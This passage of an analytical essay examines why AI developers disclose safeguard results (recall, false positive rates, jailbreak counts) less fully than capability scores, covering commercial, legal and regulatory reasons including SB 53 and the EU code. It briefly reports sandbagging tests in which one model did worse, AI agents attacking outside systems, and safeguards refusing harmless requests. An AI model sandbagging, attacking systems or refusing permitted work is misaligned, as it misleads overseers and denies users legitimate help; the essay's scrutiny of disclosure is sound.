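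These are good reasons for a company to publish, with the score, how it chose the cases, what access the attackers had, how long they worked and how it graded the answers. They are weaker reasons to publish nothing. OpenAI publishes capability scores with caveats even though they have the same problem, as the several figures for Astra on versions of ExploitBench show. Some useful comparisons don't need an industry standard. A company can run the same attacks on its old and new models, as OpenAI does for refusals, and report the false positive rate for both.

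Comparisons between companies are best made by someone who tests every model in the same way. FAR.AI's leaderboard does this, though FAR.AI has ties to the industry because it also tests models for many of the developers before release. The leaderboard's current version separates weak safeguards from strong ones but cannot rank the strong ones, because Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both finished with zero. In later versions, Timm and colleagues plan to add attacks that adapt to the model's answers, which they left out because of their cost. These attacks are the most likely to reveal a difference between the two models.

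## Commercial and legal reasons for saying less

Security concerns and the lack of standard measures don't explain some omissions, such as the number of new jailbreaks OpenAI found in Astra's safeguards. Commercial or legal interests might explain them. Companies rarely admit that such interests led them to omit a particular detail, so most of the evidence is indirect. It comes from the reasons for secrecy they give in their policies and from the pattern of what they publish and leave out.

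### Capability results as advertising

A model that can turn a software flaw into a working attack is probably also a good programmer, so a high score on a hacking test can attract customers as well as worry regulators. A safeguard classifier's high recall is less attractive to customers, since most of them will never ask for help with an attack.

OpenAI uses the same results to report risks and to market its models. It reported Astra's ExploitBench run in both the launch post and the system card. When it announced that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, it also said the model was "significantly more token efficient" than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning it needs less text to do the same work. This matters for safety because cheaper attacks are easier to repeat, but it is also a reason to buy the model.

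The page counts don't strongly support the inference that companies report capabilities in detail because the results help sales. If sales drove the reporting, the longest sections should cover the abilities that customers want most. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card has 16 pages on biological and chemical weapons and six on hacking, though far more of the company's customers write software than study pathogens. OpenAI published indicative thresholds for its biology tests but not for ExploitBench. Some biology tests, such as the virology questions, are also evidence of scientific skill, but a test of evading DNA screening has no obvious commercial appeal.

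### Trade secrets and costs

A company that has found a cheap way to stop jailbreaks may not want its rivals to copy it. It may also want to hide what its safeguards cost to run. In a two-stage system, let c₁ be the cost of the fast classifiers per request, c₂ the cost of the slower model, and φ the share of requests that the first stage passes on. The safeguards then add:

cost per request = c₁ + φ × c₂

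A rival who knew these numbers could tell how much it would save by checking less.

OpenAI's framework allows redactions to protect intellectual property, and Anthropic's policy allows them for trade secrets and "other confidential business information". These provisions are not evidence that either company has used them to withhold a safeguard result. In the clearest known case of commercial redaction, in METR's October assessment of Anthropic, the redacted material was about the speed of AI research.

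Both companies have also made some safeguard methods public, such as Constitutional Classifiers and gpt-oss-safeguard. Google DeepMind writes in its framework that some mitigations have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them, which is hard to reconcile with keeping them secret. Trade secrecy is a better reason to withhold training data, running costs or the details of a classifier than to withhold the classifier's test results, because a rival can't build a classifier from its recall.

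### What false alarms tell customers

Customers can see from a false positive rate how often the safeguards will block legitimate work. Even a low rate can matter to someone who uses an AI agent for long tasks.

If safeguards wrongly interrupt 0.1 percent of requests, a task of 200 independent requests has an 18 percent chance of at least one interruption. At 0.5 percent, the chance is 63 percent. In practice, errors cluster, so some users would have many interruptions and others none. Still, a customer choosing between two coding agents would want to know the rate, and the company with the higher rate has a reason not to publish it.

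Two days before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that the safeguards would create "more friction than we ultimately intend" and might interrupt long-running tasks and work with no apparent link to cybersecurity. It did not say how often it expected these interruptions. That omission fits the commercial explanation, but OpenAI may also have had too little ordinary traffic before launch to measure a meaningful rate.

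Other disclosures count against the commercial explanation. OpenAI published SecureBio's finding that Astra refuses harmless biology requests more often than Sol, and Anthropic made a similar admission about Fable 5.1 and cybersecurity. A company determined to hide false alarms would have left these out. Customers will notice when a model refuses harmless requests, so silence only delays their finding out.

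### Fast releases and automatic tests

OpenAI's framework is unusually direct evidence that release schedules affect testing. In April 2025, OpenAI said it was releasing better models more often and needed capability tests that "work well for a faster cadence". It expected most releases to need "few new safeguards and associated stress-testing".

This would help explain why later system cards often refer to older documents for the safeguards. Developers also have little time between releases. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, and a month of outside red-teaming, like the testing of GPT-5.6, would take 40 percent of that interval.

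However, a tight schedule explains missing tests better than missing results. OpenAI had already found the new jailbreaks in GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards when it wrote the card, and it could have added the number of jailbreaks in a few minutes. Developers can also automate safeguard tests, as OpenAI did with its jailbreak searches. Even outside testing can fit into a short schedule. SecureBio reported Astra's weakened refusals four days after it got access to the model.

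### Whether candour costs or pays

Suppose two companies have the same flaw in their safeguards, and only one discloses it. Journalists can write about that company's failure, while the other company's customers may never learn about the flaw.

After Anthropic disclosed that its biological classifiers had not covered contractor traffic, the story ran under a headline about 133 million chats with the "bioweapon filters off". Google's vaguer report on Gemini 3 Pro did not contain enough detail for a similar story. Critics could make silence less attractive by asking a company's rivals about the same issue whenever they criticise the company for an admission.

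There is no direct evidence that fear of such coverage has led a company to withhold a safeguard result, and companies have volunteered bad news several times. In October 2024, Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of its own policy during the first year. For instance, it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests. All four shortfalls concerned capability testing, and Anthropic judged that they posed minimal risk, so disclosing them was unlikely to hurt the company much.

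On the same page, Anthropic described safeguards it had not yet finished building, including a plan to plant fake model weights as bait for thieves. It published the redacted ASL-3 report seven months later, though no law required that level of detail.

Openness may also win customers. Dion Hinchcliffe, an analyst at The Futurum Group, told CIO Dive that large enterprises "already favor vendors" that can show disciplined testing and safeguards. He thought even a voluntary federal review could steer buyers towards companies with slower, more predictable releases. This is one analyst's opinion rather than sales data, but it is plausible for banks and hospitals, which must justify their choice of supplier to their regulators.

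A company can more easily publish bad results about a model it is replacing than about the one it is trying to sell. OpenAI's honeypot tests made GPT-5.6 Sol look bad, but they were good publicity for its replacement, Astra. The sandbagging tests are better evidence of candour because Astra did much worse than Sol, and OpenAI published that in Astra's system card.

### Specific claims and lawsuits

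Legal risk could make companies cautious even if candour is good for business. Under US consumer-protection law, a statement or omission can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. A claim that safeguards are "robust" is hard to disprove, but a regulator can check a claim that they catch 95 percent of harmful requests against the company's internal records. A company's lawyers might therefore prefer "robust" to the figure.

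Vagueness may not be safer, though. A new jailbreak could disprove a broad assurance that the safeguards are good enough, but not a narrow statement such as "refused 91.5 percent of our jailbreak prompts".

California's case against OpenAI depends on broad assurances of this kind. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, sued the company on 16 November 2026. In his announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he alleged that OpenAI had "misled and endangered the public" by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The state wants civil penalties and court orders to stop the conduct and remove the danger.

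The state alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it had appropriate safeguards throughout development, including robust monitoring and secure test environments. It calls these statements misleading in light of the July attack on Hugging Face, and alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. These allegations do not establish why OpenAI leaves anything out of a system card.

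The case also has little to do with the missing numbers on misuse, such as the false positive rate of Astra's misuse monitor. The state accepts that OpenAI puts safeguards in the models it releases, but alleges that the company "deliberately omits or removes" them during experiments and training.

CBS News reported in October 2026 that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations. The subpoenas reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena does not establish that anyone broke the law. The inquiry began in the summer of 2026, so it cannot explain omissions from the 2025 system cards, although a more general fear of lawsuits could.

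Saying less also carries legal risk. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications". Florida has accused the company of concealing serious risks of ChatGPT, according to Fischer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*. Four advocacy groups have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), opens with cases of AI agents attacking outside systems. The groups sued Google even though it had published far less about its safeguards than Anthropic or OpenAI.

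### When a framework becomes a legal duty

California has also made some of the companies' own promises enforceable. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and "comply with" it. It also bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. The ban does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so an honest test result should not become illegal if an attacker later finds a new jailbreak.

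The penalties are small relative to a large developer's revenue. BillTrack50 gives a maximum of $1 million, and the law counts a developer as large only if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, so one maximum penalty is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. A company would probably worry more about bad publicity or a court order.

A specific promise can expose a company to accusations of breaking the law, as an early dispute shows. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity without adding the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI rejected this reading but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

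The framework does leave room for disagreement about when it requires these safeguards. The requirement covers "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High hacking ability. OpenAI's description of the risk refers to such a model "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", meaning it can carry out long tasks without direction, but the requirement itself does not repeat that condition.

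A company could avoid such disputes by making its promises clearer or vaguer. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complains that OpenAI's framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it sets no level of assurance. But OpenAI published that version five months before SB 53 became law, so the law is unlikely to have caused the vagueness.

OpenAI and Anthropic now comply with SB 53 through documents separate from their voluntary safety frameworks. OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* for this purpose rather than its Preparedness Framework, which it says may go beyond legal requirements and use different definitions. Anthropic gives a similar explanation for its own compliance framework. The separation may also make the companies' more ambitious promises harder to enforce under SB 53, though neither company gives that as a reason. The ban on misleading statements would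 still apply to both kinds of document.

### What companies have to publish

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Those that sign prepare a detailed Model Report for the EU's AI Office, but the public may get only a summary. The table compares the code with SB 53 and the companies' own frameworks.

| Rule | Dangerous capabilities | Safeguards | Grounds for leaving things out |
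|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | "Summaries" of catastrophic risk assessments and their results | Summaries of "other steps taken to fulfill the requirements" of the framework | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws |
| EU code | A high-level account of the risk assessment results | A high-level account of the measures in place | Protecting the safeguards, sensitive commercial information |
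| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | "Capability evaluations for each Tracked Category", for major releases | "Information about safeguards we have implemented", for models beyond High | "Such as to protect intellectual property or safety" |
| Anthropic's policy | Evaluations and "their results" | Mitigations, "along with discussion of their effectiveness" | Legal duties, intellectual property, public safety, privacy; the list is not exhaustive |
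| Google DeepMind's framework | No promise to publish | No promise to publish | "Proprietary and sensitive information", when sharing with governments |

None of these rules clearly requires a company to publish a safeguard's recall, its false positive rate or the hours spent attacking it. SB 53 comes closest to treating capabilities and safeguards equally, because a catastrophic risk assessment can include tests of safeguards, but it requires only summaries. Google's brief statement that it continues to deploy mitigations for Gemini 3.1 Pro might meet that requirement, depending on how a court interprets "summaries".

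OpenAI's framework is more lopsided, since it requires the company to publish evaluations for capabilities but only "information" for safeguards. Whatever the motive, this difference is consistent with how OpenAI reports pass marks, which it often gives for capability tests and leaves out for safeguards.

Anthropic's policy is the most demanding on safeguards, since a Risk Report must discuss how well they work, how much risk remains, and noteworthy cases in which Anthropic departed from the practices it had described. The policy explicitly calls for the results of capability evaluations, but it doesn't require the discussion of how well safeguards work to include a number.

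Google DeepMind's framework contains the weakest disclosure commitment. If a model at a Critical level poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, Google DeepMind aims to share relevant information with governments, which may include test results and mitigation plans. The framework contains no equivalent promise to the public, so Google's safety reports go beyond it, though they say little about safeguards.

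The EU code also has rules on keeping reports up to date. OpenAI will consider every six months whether to update the Model Reports for its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, but safeguards can weaken while capabilities stay the same, for instance when a new jailbreak spreads. OpenAI also promises an update if something has materially undermined its reasons for accepting the risk, but it would have to judge a jailbreak serious enough to qualify.

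Redaction rules have limited effect because a company can leave out a detail without redacting it. Under SB 53, a developer that redacts a published document has to describe "the character and justification of the redaction" and keep the full text for five years. A developer that writes a shorter summary instead has arguably redacted nothing, and readers get no sign that a detail is missing. OpenAI's framework also lets the company either redact or summarize.

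Anthropic promises to disclose every redaction in its public Risk Reports and to try to give a brief justification. Outside review is mandatory only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the redactions are so important that readers "could not meaningfully assess" Anthropic's conclusions. Heavy redactions about biological safeguards would not require a review if no model in the report had crossed that threshold, although Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could still request one.
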